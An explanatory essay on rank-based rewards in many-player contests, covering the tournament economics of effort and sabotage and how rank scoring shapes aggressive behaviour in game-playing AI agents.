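# Rewards for final rank in many-player contests and the incentive to damage rivals

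## What does a reward for final rank pay for?

A rank-based reward, or placement reward, depends on a participant's final position relative to the others, not on its own score. Race organisers pay by finishing position, firms promote the best performer in a cohort, and designers of video games and AI training environments often score matches by finishing order. Economists have modelled promotions as contests of this kind since Edward Lazear and Sherwin Rosen did so in 1981. A contest of three or more participants without fixed teams is a free-for-all. It is a battle royale if participants drop out one by one and are ranked by the order in which they do so.

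*Ranking Games* (Brandt, Fischer and colleagues, 2008) formally defines games with rewards for final rank. Every player likes a higher rank at least as well as a lower one, strictly prefers first place to last, and does not care how the others are placed. Because of the last condition, a rival's loss has no value in itself. For example, if a rival falls from second place to fourth and the leader stays first, the leader's reward does not change. Harming a rival benefits a player only if it raises that player's own rank or makes an insecure rank safer.

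### One match, five scorings

In an invented free-for-all game, Ana, Ben, Cleo and Dan run around an arena collecting coins, and each of them can shoot. A player who is shot leaves the arena but keeps the coins they have. In one match, Ben shoots Dan, then Cleo shoots Ana and later Ben. Cleo is the only one left, so the match ends. Ana has 12 coins, Ben 10, Cleo 9 and Dan 3. Who did best?

| Scoring | Ana | Ben | Cleo | Dan | What a player wants |
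|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winner-take-all, by coins | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | The most coins; second place is worth no more than fourth |
| Graded placement, by coins | 1 | 1/3 | −1/3 | −1 | To gain a place, or not to lose one, anywhere in the order |
| Order of elimination | −1/3 | 1/3 | 1 | −1 | To outlast the others; coins do not count |
| Graded placement by coins, plus 1/2 per elimination | 1 | 5/6 | 2/3 | −1 | A better place, and knockouts for their own sake |
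| Own score alone | 12 | 10 | 9 | 3 | Coins, however many the others have |

The value of Cleo's last shot depends on how the match is scored. By order of elimination, the shot made the difference between a score of 1/3 and 1. By coins, it was a mistake, because it ended the match while Cleo was one coin behind Ben. With the bonus, it earned half a point but gave up the chance to overtake Ben, which would have been worth 2/3. If only Cleo's own coins counted, the shot just stopped Cleo from collecting more.

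All five scorings, or close variants of them, occur in research on game-playing programs. In the many-player tic-tac-toe in *Colosseum RL* (Shmakov, Lanier and colleagues, 2019), the winner gets 1 and everyone else gets −1. Brandt and colleagues call this a single-winner game. They also describe the single-loser game, in which all that matters is not coming last, as in one round of musical chairs. *Arena* (Song, Wojcicki and colleagues, 2019), a toolkit for building multi-agent games, includes reward by "order of death" as a standard option. *Study and Improvement of Search Algorithms in Multi-Player Perfect-Information Games* (Cohen-Solal, 2026) uses Quadamazons, a four-player board game with rewards of 1, 0, −1 and −2 in reverse order of elimination if everyone runs out of moves. If one player can still move, the rewards become s, 0, −s and −2s, where s is the number of moves that player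 has left. The prize spread, the difference in reward between a better and a worse position, then grows with the winner's margin.

Some shooting games include elimination bonuses. *ROAR* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) puts four agents built on multimodal language models into an arena that a toxic zone gradually covers, and scores each agent by the opponents it has defeated and the time it has survived. Such a bonus gives a player a reason to attack even a rival who was never going to catch up, which a reward for placement alone would not do.

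The choice between winner-take-all and graded placement matters even when nobody means to attack anyone. Geles, Bauersfeld and colleagues (2026), in *Superhuman Safe and Agile Racing through Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, ran more than 64,000 simulated four-drone races between programs trained in different ways. Programs trained alone, for pure speed, took the largest share of first places but failed to finish most of their races, and their crashes were mainly into other drones. Programs trained against a varied pool of opponents won less often but rarely came last. Geles and colleagues remark that a winner-takes-all contest may favour the fast, reckless programs, while any scoring that rewards consistent finishing favours the careful ones. A rank-based reward can therefore encourage conduct that damages rivals as a by-product, even when the damage itself brings no gain.

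Even own score, which looks like the most harmless scoring in the table, can give players a reason to harm rivals. Song and colleagues call a reward isolated if nothing that others do can change it. Coins in a shared arena are not isolated, because shooting Dan leaves the coins Dan would have picked up for other players. Shooting Dan may therefore raise a player's reward under all five scorings, but under own score the reason is only to remove an obstacle, and Dan's total doesn't matter. The score can also be confused with the aim. Cohen-Solal's search program picks the move that maximises the moving player's own value, and Cohen-Solal concedes that this need not be optimal, since the real objective is to end up ahead of the opponents.

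In Japanese mahjong, a four-player tile game of several rounds, the final reward depends on the ranking of the accumulated scores, so the best move for a player's rank can differ from the one that earns the most points. Li, Koyamada and colleagues (2020), in *Suphx*, built a program that outranked nearly all human players on the Tenhou platform. They note that a player with a big lead late in the game may deliberately let the third- or fourth-placed player win a round, because that keeps first place safe. The program also follows a fixed rule in the last round: if declaring a winning hand would still leave it in last place overall, it does not declare. A reward for final rank can therefore favor giving up points, and even helping a rival who does not threaten the player's own rank.

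### From a reward to a trained agent

When the player is a program, "wants" in the table is shorthand. A reward is a number that the rules assign to a player, after a move or at the end. A policy is a rule that maps what the player can observe to an action, or to a probability for each possible action. Reinforcement learning is a family of training methods that adjust a policy by trial and error to increase its expected total reward. These methods strengthen any behavior that has tended to raise the reward, including behavior the designer never had in mind.

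A reward for final rank is hard to credit to individual decisions, because it arrives once, after hundreds of them. Li and colleagues therefore trained a second network on the records of top human players to predict the final reward after each round. They scored each round by how much it changed that prediction. A leader's deliberate loss can therefore count as a good round, even though another player won the points.

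In training, the opponents are often current or older copies of the learner, an approach called self-play. *Self-Play Reinforcement Learning under Imperfect Information in Big 2* (2026) describes the simplest arrangement for a four-player card game, in which one policy plays all four seats and learns from the decisions made in each. Shmakov and colleagues instead freeze the opponents until the learner beats them often enough (in half of the games, or in 80 per cent of them), and then replace them with the improved version. In both arrangements each seat has its own reward, so when the policy in Ana's seat harms Ben, its reward doesn't depend on whether a copy of the same policy is playing Ben.

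### Why two players are a special case

A game is constant-sum if its rewards add up to the same total whatever happens, and zero-sum if that total is zero. Graded placement with the same scale for everyone is zero-sum as long as there are no ties, since 1, 1/3, −1/3 and −1 add up to zero whoever gets which. Winner-take-all always adds up to 1. With an elimination bonus, the total depends on how many players were eliminated, and with own score, it depends on how many coins the players found. In Big 2, the winner gains one point for each card left in the losers' hands, and each loser loses one point for each of their own cards, so the game is zero-sum even though it doesn't reward rank. Conversely, Brandt and colleagues show that a ranking game with three players need not be constant-sum when the players value the ranks differently, for example when two care only about winning and the third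 only about not coming last.

Zero-sum is a very strong condition with two players, because each player's reward is the negative of the other's. If Ben loses a point, Ana gains it, since there is nobody else to receive it. Hurting the opponent is therefore the same as helping oneself. Every rank-based reward for two players is zero-sum, up to a constant, because there is only one better place and one worse.

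On this rests the minimax theorem, which John von Neumann proved in 1928. It covers every two-player zero-sum game with finitely many options, and it allows players to choose among their options at random. The theorem says that each such game has a number, its value, with two properties. One player has a strategy that secures at least the value on average, whatever the opponent does, and the opponent has a strategy that concedes no more than the value, whatever the first player does. In symbols, with u for the first player's expected reward and x and y for the two strategies,

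max over x of (min over y of u(x, y)) = min over y of (max over x of u(x, y)) = V.

In rock-paper-scissors V is 0, and either player can secure it on average by choosing each gesture with probability 1/3. Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2020) note in *Learning to Resolve Alliance Dilemmas in Many-Player Zero-Sum Games* that a player therefore need not, in principle, adapt to the opponent.

A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, such that no player can gain by changing strategy alone. In a two-player zero-sum game, this is equivalent to the guarantee above, but with a third player it no longer is. Cohen-Solal lists the minimax theorem among the properties that are lost. In an example from Brandt and colleagues, Alice, Bob and Charlie decide at the same moment whether to raise a hand. Alice wins if the number of raised hands is odd, Bob if it is two, and Charlie if it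 is zero. Alice can win half the time by tossing a coin, whatever the others do. Bob and Charlie can't guarantee themselves any chance of winning, because the other two players can always prevent either of them from winning. The three guarantees add up to half the prize, whereas in a two-player zero-sum game the two guarantees add up to all of it. Who gets the other half depends on how the players treat one another.

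Nash equilibrium is correspondingly less informative. It rules out gains from one player changing strategy alone, but not gains from two players changing together. Hughes and colleagues study some of these situations as alliance dilemmas. The label "zero-sum" doesn't help much either because, as Brandt and colleagues recall, any game becomes constant-sum if one adds a dummy player who makes no choices and whose payoff keeps the total fixed. The fixed total in a free-for-all therefore doesn't determine who gains when a player loses.

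### Bystanders and outsiders

"Third party" can mean either a bystander or an outsider. A bystander is a contestant who stays out of a particular attack or fight. Ben was a bystander when Cleo shot Ana, and the shot improved Ben's prospects as well as Cleo's because the leader could no longer collect coins. An outsider is someone who is affected by the contest but has no place in its ranking, such as a customer of a firm whose managers undermine each other in a race for promotion, or a spectator beneath a drone race.

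A rank-based reward bears directly on bystanders, because their positions help determine everyone else's. It doesn't cover outsiders, so it gives no direct reason to hurt or spare them. They come to harm if hurting them happens to be useful, or if another part of the reward function rewards it. In the cooperative level of Wang and colleagues' shooting game, for example, the team earns extra points for hunting harmless chickens that wander about. Even a two-player game, which has no bystanders, can have many outsiders. Evidence that an agent attacks its ranked rivals is therefore weak evidence about how it would treat people outside the contest.

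### Incentive, behaviour, disposition

A player has an incentive to harm others when a harmful action would raise that player's expected reward, given the rules and what the others are doing. One can work this out on paper before any agent exists. Harmful behaviour is the harm an agent actually does, which one can find by watching the agent or counting its harmful actions. A disposition to harm is a tendency to harm others that persists when doing so no longer raises the agent's expected reward.

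A more competitive reward can lead to less fighting, as experiments in *Multi-Agent Interplay in a Competitive Survival Environment* (Fanti, 2023) show. Fanti trained agents in a simulated battle royale with a shrinking safe zone, healing items and a short-range weapon, and varied how competitive the reward was. In the least competitive version, an agent earned 1 for each time step it stayed alive, a kill earned nothing, and the episode ran until every agent was dead. Fanti saw no clear incentive to fight, yet the agents almost always struck an opponent who came within reach. In a more competitive version, a dead agent lost 1 per step and the episode stopped as soon as one agent was left. The agents learned to hold back when an opponent was in range, and kills nearly vanished. In the most competitive version, an agent earned 100 for a kill and lost 100 for dying, and kills still stayed close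 to zero.

The arithmetic of the reward explains a good part of this seemingly backwards behaviour. In the middle version, a kill ended the episode and stopped the killer from earning one point per step, so agents scored more by keeping the peace, whatever the designer called the setting. Much the same may hold for the harshest version, where Fanti suggests that staying alive could earn more than the bonus for a kill. The blows in the mildest version are harder to explain. Perhaps a rival's death left more healing items, or perhaps attacking lowered the agent's reward so little that training did not discourage it. The runs were short, and those that Fanti calls free-for-all had only two agents, so they provide no evidence about bystanders. Still, the results are a good reason not to infer an incentive from the name of a reward, or behaviour from an incentive.

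They also don't show whether an agent has a disposition to attack. Testing for one would require moving a trained agent, without further training, to a setting where attacks bring no benefit and counting the attacks that remain. If the agent stops, it had learned when attacks are useful; if it continues, it has either acquired a more lasting tendency to attack or failed to detect that the rules are different. Further tests would be needed to distinguish those two explanations.

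The relevant comparison for rank-based rewards is two-player zero-sum training, the setting in which programs mastered chess and Go. That setting already rewards a player in full for every point the opponent loses. In a free-for-all, a player can also choose which rival to harm, and other contestants may get part of the benefit. Do rank-based rewards encourage harm that two-player zero-sum rewards do not?

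## Why does paying by rank make sabotage worthwhile?

The incentive is easiest to see when two people compete for one promotion. Lazear and Rosen (1981), in *Rank-Order Tournaments as Optimum Labor Contracts*, explain why a firm would offer such a prize. They point out that a vice-president's salary may triple on the day of promotion to president, even though the person's skills have not tripled that day. They explain the president's salary as a prize that motivates everybody lower down who hopes to win it. Taking this reasoning one step further shows why the prize can also motivate people to damage each other's work.

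### Effort, luck and the prize spread

Suppose Ana and Ben work for the same firm. Each chooses how much effort to put in, and luck does the rest. Ana's output is

q_A = e_A + ε_A,

where e_A is effort and ε_A is luck, which averages zero. Ben's output has the same form, with separate luck from the same distribution. Whoever produces more gets the larger prize W₁ and the other gets W₂, however narrow the margin. The prize spread is Δ = W₁ − W₂.

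Ana wins if Ana's lead in effort is greater than Ben's lead in luck. Write G(x) for the probability that Ben's lead in luck is less than x, and C(e) for the cost of effort. Ana's expected payoff is then

W₂ + Δ · G(e_A − e_B) − C(e_A).

A little more effort raises Ana's chance of winning by g(e_A − e_B) per unit, where g is the slope of G, also known as the density of the luck difference. Ana therefore adds effort until the expected gain from another unit, Δ · g(e_A − e_B), has fallen to its marginal cost, C′(e_A). Ben solves the same problem with the same costs, so in equilibrium they choose the same effort e, each wins half the time, and

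Δ · g(0) = C′(e).

The density at zero, g(0), measures how likely a small change in output is to decide the contest. If g(0) is 0.02, one extra unit of output raises the chance of winning by about two percentage points. With normally distributed luck, this means the difference in luck has a standard deviation of about 20 units.

The level of pay does not appear in the condition, so raising both prizes by the same amount makes the job more attractive but doesn't make anyone work harder. The incentive depends on the product of spread and density, so a large spread alone doesn't guarantee a strong incentive. When luck plays a bigger part, an extra unit of effort changes the result less often, and the firm needs a wider spread to get the same effort, as Lazear and Rosen (1979) explain in the working paper that preceded the article.

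The formula also fails if luck plays too small a part. Suppose effort e costs e²/2 and the prize spread is 100. With a density of 0.02, each worker chooses an effort of 2, which costs 2. If luck shrank to a tenth as much, the density would be 0.2 and the formula would give an effort of 20, which costs 200. No worker would accept that cost for an even chance of winning an extra 100, so the equilibrium breaks down. Lazear and Rosen conclude that contests of this kind work only when chance is a significant factor.

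### Why a firm would pay by rank

Instead of running a tournament, a firm can pay a piece rate, which is a fixed amount for each unit produced. If a unit is worth V to the firm, competition between firms pushes the piece rate up to V, and workers increase their effort until the marginal cost of producing another unit is V. This is efficient because any further unit would cost the worker more than it is worth to the firm.

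A tournament can produce the same effort. Firms competing for workers must pay out, on average, everything the workers produce, so each worker can expect V·e − C(e). Workers go to the firm whose prize spread maximizes this amount. That spread is V/g(0), which again makes marginal cost equal to V. With a wider spread, workers would compete too hard, and another firm could attract them by offering a narrower one.

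The result holds for risk-neutral workers, who care only about their average earnings. Two people who work equally hard end up with very different pay, but each earns as much on average as under the piece rate. Lazear and Rosen liken the arrangement to a bet in which both workers put up a stake and the winner takes both.

If paying by rank and paying by output are equally efficient, a firm can choose whichever is easier to run. Ranking workers often costs less than measuring how much each one produced. Lazear and Rosen suggest that this is why sales staff typically earn piece rates while executives compete for promotion.

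Paying by rank also removes the effect of luck that all workers share. Suppose a recession, or a supervisor who marks everyone down, lowers Ana's and Ben's measured output by ten units each. Under a piece rate, both lose pay. In a tournament, the ten units cancel when the firm compares the two outputs, but each worker is also exposed to the other's individual luck. If individual luck has variance σ² and common luck has variance τ², the relevant variance is σ² + τ² under a piece rate and 2σ² in a tournament. The tournament is therefore less noisy when common luck varies more than individual luck. This can make it attractive to risk-averse workers, although Lazear and Rosen could not find a general rule for when such workers would prefer it.

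Comparing two workers' results cancels out whatever affects both equally, but the comparison still reflects whatever affects only one of them, including any damage done by the other.

### The same spread rewards damage

In Lazear and Rosen's model, workers can improve their chances of winning only by working harder. *Pay Equality and Industrial Politics* (Lazear 1989) added sabotage, an action that lowers another worker's output but also has a downside for the worker who takes it. *Sabotage in Contests* (Chowdhury and Gürtler 2015), a survey of the economic literature, gives the example of Microsoft engineers who withheld information from colleagues when the company ranked its employees against each other.

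Tachibanaki and Takeuchi (2004), in *Treatment of Hawks and Doves*, use a two-worker model based largely on Lazear's. If s_B is the amount of sabotage that Ben directs at Ana, Ana's output becomes

q_A = e_A − s_B + ε_A.

Apart from luck, Ana's lead over Ben is now (e_A + s_A) − (e_B + s_B). A unit of sabotage by Ana improves Ana's lead exactly as much as a unit of effort, because lowering Ben's output by one has the same effect on the ranking as raising Ana's by one. When both workers behave alike, the equilibrium therefore has two conditions:

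Δ · g(0) = marginal cost of effort,

Δ · g(0) = marginal cost of sabotage.

The left-hand sides are identical, so a firm that widens the spread to encourage work raises the return to sabotage by the same amount. Only the cost of sabotage discourages workers from it. Under a piece rate, by contrast, lowering Ben's output would not change Ana's pay.

### A worked example

If the prize spread is 100 and the density is 0.02, an extra unit of either effort or sabotage adds 2 to expected prize money. If effort e costs e²/2 and sabotage s costs s², their marginal costs are e and 2s. Setting both marginal costs equal to 2 gives e = 2 and s = 1.

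Each worker produces 2 units on average and loses half of that, 1 unit, to the other's sabotage. The two acts of sabotage cancel out in the ranking, so each worker still wins half the time but has spent 1 on sabotage.

However, either worker would be worse off if they alone stopped sabotaging. The table shows each worker's expected payoff above the losing prize if both keep their effort at 2, rounded to whole numbers, with Ana's payoff first.

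| | Ben does not sabotage | Ben sabotages |
|---|---|---|
| Ana does not sabotage | 48, 48 | 46, 49 |
| Ana sabotages | 49, 46 | 47, 47 |

Whatever Ben does, Ana gains 1 by sabotaging, and the same is true for Ben. Yet both would be better off if neither sabotaged. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and it could not arise in a two-player zero-sum game, where no change benefits both players. The prizes here add up to a fixed total, but the payoffs do not, because effort and sabotage use up resources that nobody gets back.

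Ana and Ben would therefore benefit from a truce. They would benefit even more from agreeing to stop working, since each would then have an even chance of the prize, worth 50, without any effort. Lazear and Rosen rule out such deals by assuming that the contestants do not communicate or collude. An employer would gain from the truce but lose from the agreement to stop working, so it has reason to be wary of friendly contestants as well as hostile ones.

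The employer is not competing in this contest but may lose more from sabotage than the workers do. If a unit of output is worth 2 and wages are already fixed, the employer loses 4 and the two workers lose 2 between them.

In this example, effort stays at 2 whether or not sabotage is possible, because each activity has its own cost. *Sabotage in Contests* (Amegashie, 2013) instead uses a similar two-player model in which the cost depends on the sum of the two activities, as if they drew on the same limited time. The prize spread then determines only the sum, and each unit of sabotage replaces a unit of productive effort. Output falls both because workers produce less and because sabotage destroys part of what they produce.

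### Narrowing the prize spread

Personnel managers often defend similar pay for similar jobs by saying it reduces conflict among workers. Lazear was not convinced that it improves morale, since better workers may resent it, but argued that when pay depends on relative performance, a narrower pay spread reduces uncooperative behaviour. His main result is that some narrowing, known as wage compression, is efficient.

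In the worked example, halving the spread to 50 halves sabotage, from 1 to 0.5, but also halves effort, from 2 to 1. In the table below, a unit of output is worth 2, and the net gain is the value of a worker's output minus the cost of that worker's effort and sabotage.

| Prize spread | Effort | Sabotage | Output | Net gain per worker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100, sabotage impossible | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
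| 100 | 2 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| 50 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 33.3 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The best spread is a third of what it would be without sabotage. It turns a loss into a gain, but only a sixth of the gain the firm and the worker could have had if sabotage were impossible.

Output falls as the spread narrows. With these costs, sabotage is always half of effort, so narrowing the spread cannot reduce its share and is worthwhile only because the workers waste less effort. An employer will therefore want a narrower spread only if it has to compensate them for that waste, as it does in a competitive labour market. Harbring and Irlenbusch (2009), in *Sabotage in Tournaments*, analyse a case where the employer does not have to provide this compensation. Three agents compete for one prize, each act of sabotage lowers the output of both rivals, and the employer's payoff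 depends only on total output and the wage bill. In equilibrium, sabotage destroys four-sevenths of what the agents produce, but the employer should still choose the widest spread available because output net of sabotage keeps rising with it.

Narrowing the spread between prizes raises output only if sabotage responds to the spread more strongly than effort does. Amegashie thinks this is likely in organisations where destructive behaviour is already common. Tachibanaki and Takeuchi go further and assume that aggressive workers, whom they call hawks, find sabotage easier than effort. Two competing hawks then destroy more than they produce, so expected output is negative at any positive spread. Tachibanaki and Takeuchi attribute the negative figure to their simple production function, but it still shows that output depends heavily on which activity workers find easier.

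Theories of prize design that consider only effort tend to recommend concentrating prizes at the top rather than compressing them. *Robust Tournaments* (2025) looks for prizes that work well when the organiser does not know how luck is distributed, and gives a large share of the budget to first place. In *Optimal Prize Design in Parallel Rank-order Contests* (2025), several organisers compete for participants. If they value effort at least as much at higher ranks as at lower ones, each does best with a winner-take-all prize, whatever the others do. When contestants can interfere with each other's work, such prizes also create the largest reward for sabotage.

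Narrowing the pay gap between ranks can also shift the loss of effort from one worker to another. *Dynamically Sabotage-Proof Tournaments* (Ishida, 2012) models a two-period contest in which a less able worker may turn to sabotage after learning how good the other is. The firm can prevent this by attaching most of the reward to the first period, but the less able worker may then stop trying in the second. If the firm instead attaches most of the reward to the second period, the abler worker may hold back in the first to avoid looking like a threat. Ishida finds that, under fairly general conditions, no contract gets full effort from both workers in both periods without inviting sabotage.

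### Making sabotage expensive, or not ranking at all

Narrowing the spread weakens the incentives for both effort and sabotage, whereas a penalty can target sabotage alone. In the worked example, if the firm fines a worker 1 for each unit of sabotage, the marginal cost of sabotage becomes 1 + 2s. At a spread of 50, the first unit then costs as much as it could bring in, so nobody sabotages. Effort and output are both 1, and the net gain rises from 0.25 to 1.5. A fine of 2 per unit would prevent sabotage even at the full spread of 100 and restore the whole gain of 2. Nobody pays either fine, because each deters all sabotage.

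Penalties may not deter sabotage, because it is hard to detect. A firm that catches only half of all sabotage has to double the fine for the same deterrent effect, but Chowdhury and Gürtler note that the harshest penalty many organisers can impose is taking away the prize. They describe a proposal by Curry and Mongrain, originally made for cheating, to pass the forfeited prize on to another contestant. A contestant who breaks the rules then also risks missing out on a prize that someone else has forfeited.

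People who sabotage rivals risk formal punishment, but Ishida also counts a bad conscience and a damaged reputation among the deterrents. Ishida notes that sabotage is easier for people who work closely together, and Lazear accordingly recommended keeping rivals apart. Amegashie recounts Lazear's example of the telephone company AT&T, which before its break-up usually chose its president from the heads of its subsidiaries, because competition within head office seemed to produce more sabotage. Considering external candidates also discourages sabotage, since employees can outperform them but can hardly interfere with their work.

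A firm could also try to admit only people who dislike harming others. But according to Chowdhury and Gürtler, states of mind are hard to observe, and aggressive workers have no reason to choose contests designed for them. Adding contestants may also help, for a reason Kai Konrad identified that applies only when there are more than two.

The most radical remedy is to stop paying by rank. Chowdhury and Gürtler cite Drago and Turnbull, who proposed this for workplaces where sabotage is a serious threat. The firm could return to piece rates or pay a bonus to anyone whose output exceeds a fixed standard. Lazear and Rosen show that competing against a suitable standard gives workers the same incentive to work as competing against a rival. Ben's output then doesn't affect Ana's pay, so she has no financial reason to sabotage him.

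However, the firm loses the advantages of paying by rank. It has to measure output instead of just comparing it, and its workers' pay again depends on luck that affects them all. The remedy also does not remove every motive for harm, since Ana and Ben may still compete for the same customers, much as the players in the arena compete for coins.

### Sabotage is not spite

In all these models, the saboteur only wants the prize. Chowdhury and Gürtler use this motive to distinguish sabotage from conduct that looks similar. A saboteur intends to damage a rival and does so for material benefit.

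Punishment typically responds to a broken norm or perceived unfairness, and people often punish without expecting to gain. But an act labeled punishment can be sabotage, because a powerful contestant can invent the norm. Burma's military rulers put Aung San Suu Kyi under house arrest around the time of an election that her party won, and Chowdhury and Gürtler count this supposed punishment as sabotage.

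Cheating usually means improving one's own performance illegally, for instance by doping. It overlaps with sabotage when the illegal act harms the opponent. Chowdhury and Gürtler cite the allegation that the boxer Sonny Liston fought Muhammad Ali with a substance on his gloves that irritated Ali's eyes. Much sabotage is legal, however, such as advertising the weaknesses of a competitor's product. Risk-taking differs from both because it needs no victim. The crashes among Geles and colleagues' drones were a by-product of speed, not sabotage.

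Pleasure in harming others, which Chowdhury and Gürtler call nastiness, is the hardest motive to distinguish from ambition. They mention experiments in which participants can destroy other people's money without any material benefit to themselves. In a contest, a spiteful player may act exactly like a merely ambitious one.

Varying the prize spread can help to separate spite from ambition. Suppose Ana, in the worked example, enjoys each unit of damage to Ben as much as 0.5 in pay. Her return to sabotage is then 2.5 instead of 2, and she chooses 1.25 units instead of 1. An observer who sees only this contest could not tell whether Ana is spiteful or simply finds sabotage a little easier than Ben does. If the firm abolishes the spread, a worker motivated only by ambition stops sabotaging, while Ana continues with 0.25 units, as someone with a grudge might.

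## What changes when there are more than two players?

When Ana and Ben are the only candidates for a promotion, damage to Ben's work helps Ana as much as an equal improvement in her own. This is no longer true if Cleo is also a candidate. Extra effort by Ana helps only Ana, but damage to Ben's work also improves Cleo's chances, without any effort or risk on Cleo's part.

### The attacker's share

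Suppose that the rewards of n contestants always add up to the same total, and that an attack lowers the victim's expected reward by L. The other contestants must then gain L between them. The attacker's share, a, is the fraction of L that goes to the attacker. If the attack costs c, it is worthwhile only if

a · L > c.

With two contestants, the attacker's share of the victim's loss, a, is 1. With n contestants, the shares of everyone except the victim add up to 1, so they average 1/(n − 1). In a symmetric contest, where an attack helps all of them equally, a is also 1/(n − 1). The attacker still bears the whole cost. An attack that costs 1 and takes 3 from the victim therefore earns a profit of 2 with two contestants and 0.5 with three, breaks even with four, and makes a loss with five or more.

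With five contestants, the attack is worth 0.75 to each of the four who are not its victim, or 3 in total. They would be willing to split the cost of 1, but each would rather let someone else carry out the attack. Amegashie therefore compares sabotage to a public good.

In an asymmetric contest, the attacker's share can be far from the average. It can even be negative, for instance if Ben's collapse frees a stronger rival who had been busy holding Ben off. An attack uses up time and ammunition, which no one else receives, but if it also weakens the attacker's own position in the contest, the other players gain the reward that the attacker loses.

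### Why sabotage suits small fields

Konrad (2000), in *Sabotage in Rent-Seeking Contests*, studied lobbying, where an interest group can promote its own project or undermine a particular rival. Konrad concluded that sabotage is a "small number" phenomenon, because undermining one rival also helps contestants who took no part in it.

The model needs a rule for how effort and sabotage translate into a chance of winning. Stäbler (2024), in *Disclosure Policy in Contests with Sabotage and Group Size Uncertainty*, follows Konrad and writes contestant i's performance as

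y_i = e_i / (1 + S_i),

where e_i is i's effort and S_i is all the sabotage that i suffers. One unit of sabotage halves the performance of a rival who has suffered none so far, and a second unit cuts it to a third. A contestant's chance of winning is their own performance divided by the sum of everyone's performances.

Suppose the prize is W, all n contestants perform equally well, and nobody has sabotaged anyone yet. If one contestant then sabotages a single rival slightly, the rival loses expected prize money at a rate of (n − 1)W/n² per unit of sabotage. The attacker gains W/n² per unit, which is 1/(n − 1) of the rival's loss. The table gives these rates for a prize of 100, when each unit of sabotage costs 1.

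| Contestants | Victim's loss per unit | Attacker's gain per unit | Attacker's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25 | 25 | 1 |
| 3 | 22.2 | 11.1 | 1/2 |
| 5 | 16 | 4 | 1/4 |
| 10 | 9 | 1 | 1/9 |
| 20 | 4.75 | 0.25 | 1/19 |

The attacker's gain from damaging a rival falls with the square of the number of contestants. In a larger field, each rival has a lower chance of winning and so less to lose, and the attacker gets a smaller share of that loss. With twenty contestants, the gain from a small amount of sabotage is only a quarter of its cost.

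Total effort is not diluted in this way. Without sabotage, each contestant in the model exerts effort of (n − 1)W/n², so total effort rises from 50 with two contestants to 95 with twenty. Amegashie points out that this usual result may not hold when sabotage is possible, because adding contestants also removes a reason to sabotage.

The number of entrants can be a poor guide to n, however. Riedl, Grad and Lettl (2024), in *Competition and Collaboration in Crowdsourcing Communities*, analysed 38 million ratings on Threadless, a design-contest site where contestants also rate each other's entries. They note that marking down one entry raises the chances of all the others, yet the more skilled contestants still marked down their closest competitors. A dishonest rating takes almost no effort, so even a tiny share of the benefit may be enough to motivate one. Most entries probably also had little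 chance of winning, which would leave a skilled contestant with only a few real rivals.

### Places in a four-player race

When rewards depend on finishing position, the attacker's share can be much larger or smaller than 1/(n − 1). Suppose Ana, Ben, Cleo and Dan are in first, second, third and fourth place near the end of a race that pays 1, 1/3, −1/3 and −1 for those places. Cleo can push one rival down the order, and nothing else will change the result.

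| Cleo's attack | Victim's loss | Cleo's gain | Others' gain | Cleo's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana falls to second | 2/3 | 0 | Ben 2/3 | 0 |
| Ana falls to third | 4/3 | 2/3 | Ben 2/3 | 1/2 |
| Ana falls to last | 2 | 2/3 | Ben 2/3, Dan 2/3 | 1/3 |
| Ben falls to third | 2/3 | 2/3 | none | 1 |
| Ben falls to last | 4/3 | 2/3 | Dan 2/3 | 1/2 |
| Dan stays last | 0 | 0 | none | none |

Sending the leader to last place moves everyone else up one rank, so each of them gains 2/3, which is only part of what the leader loses. If Cleo harms Ben enough to overtake him, Cleo also gains 2/3, but this equals Ben's entire loss, so the contest between them works like a two-player game. Cleo gains nothing by harming Dan, who is already behind.

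In general, a victim who drops k places loses k times 2/3, and each of the k racers who pass the victim gains 2/3. An attacker who is one of those k racers therefore gains 1/k of the victim's loss, and any other attacker gains nothing. This share depends on how far the victim falls, not on how many racers there are.

A player can gain at most one place by harming a single rival. Once that rival has fallen behind, further damage helps only other players who might overtake that rival. A reward graded by final place therefore encourages just enough damage to get past a rival, whereas a reward based on the margin would continue to encourage damage after that.

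If the order is less certain, a player can also gain by harming a rival who is behind. Suppose Dan has a 30 per cent chance of overtaking Cleo before the finish. Eliminating that chance is worth 0.3 × 2/3 = 0.2 to Cleo, who again gains everything her victim loses.

Suppose Ana is first, Ben second and Cleo third in a winner-take-all contest, where first place is worth 1 and every other place 0. If Ana is brought down, she loses 1 and Ben gains it. An attack on Ben alone changes nobody's reward. Cleo has to bring down both rivals to gain anything, and the second attack then earns the whole prize. Only Ben can win with one attack. When rewards are graded by rank, contestants further back also have rewards to compete for. Hsueh finds in *Selection Efficiency in Multiple-Prize Tournaments with Sabotage* that multiple prizes can redirect sabotage towards weaker opponents.

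The comparison is simpler at the start, when all four players have equal chances. If Ana drops out and comes last, Ana's expected reward under graded placement falls from 0 to −1, and each of the others gains 1/3. Under winner-take-all, Ana loses a 1/4 chance of the prize, and each of the others gains a 1/12 chance. An attacker therefore gains 1/3 of what Ana loses in both cases. The attacker's gain is smaller under winner-take-all even if the rewards cover the same range. If the winner got 1 and everyone else got −1, it would be 1/6, half as much as under graded placement.

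### One attack on every rival

The dilution disappears if an attack hits every rival at once. Suppose Cleo spills oil on the track, which slows Ana, Ben and Dan and lets Cleo win. Cleo's reward rises from −1/3 to 1, a gain of 4/3. Ana and Ben drop one place and lose 2/3 each, while Dan is still last. Cleo's gain equals the rivals' total loss because no bystander shares the benefit, so the contest is in effect a two-player game between Cleo and everybody else.

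In the three-agent contest that Harbring and Irlenbusch analysed, each act of sabotage lowers the output of both rivals, so a unit of sabotage improves the saboteur's chances as much as a unit of effort, just as it does with two contestants.

Stäbler also assumes that a single payment buys equal sabotage against every rival, and yet derives less sabotage in larger groups. In the symmetric solution, each contestant chooses

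s = W/n² − 1/(n − 1),

or zero if this is negative. For a prize of 100, s is 24 with two contestants, 10.6 with three, 0.9 with ten and zero with a hundred. This seems to contradict the argument about Cleo's oil.

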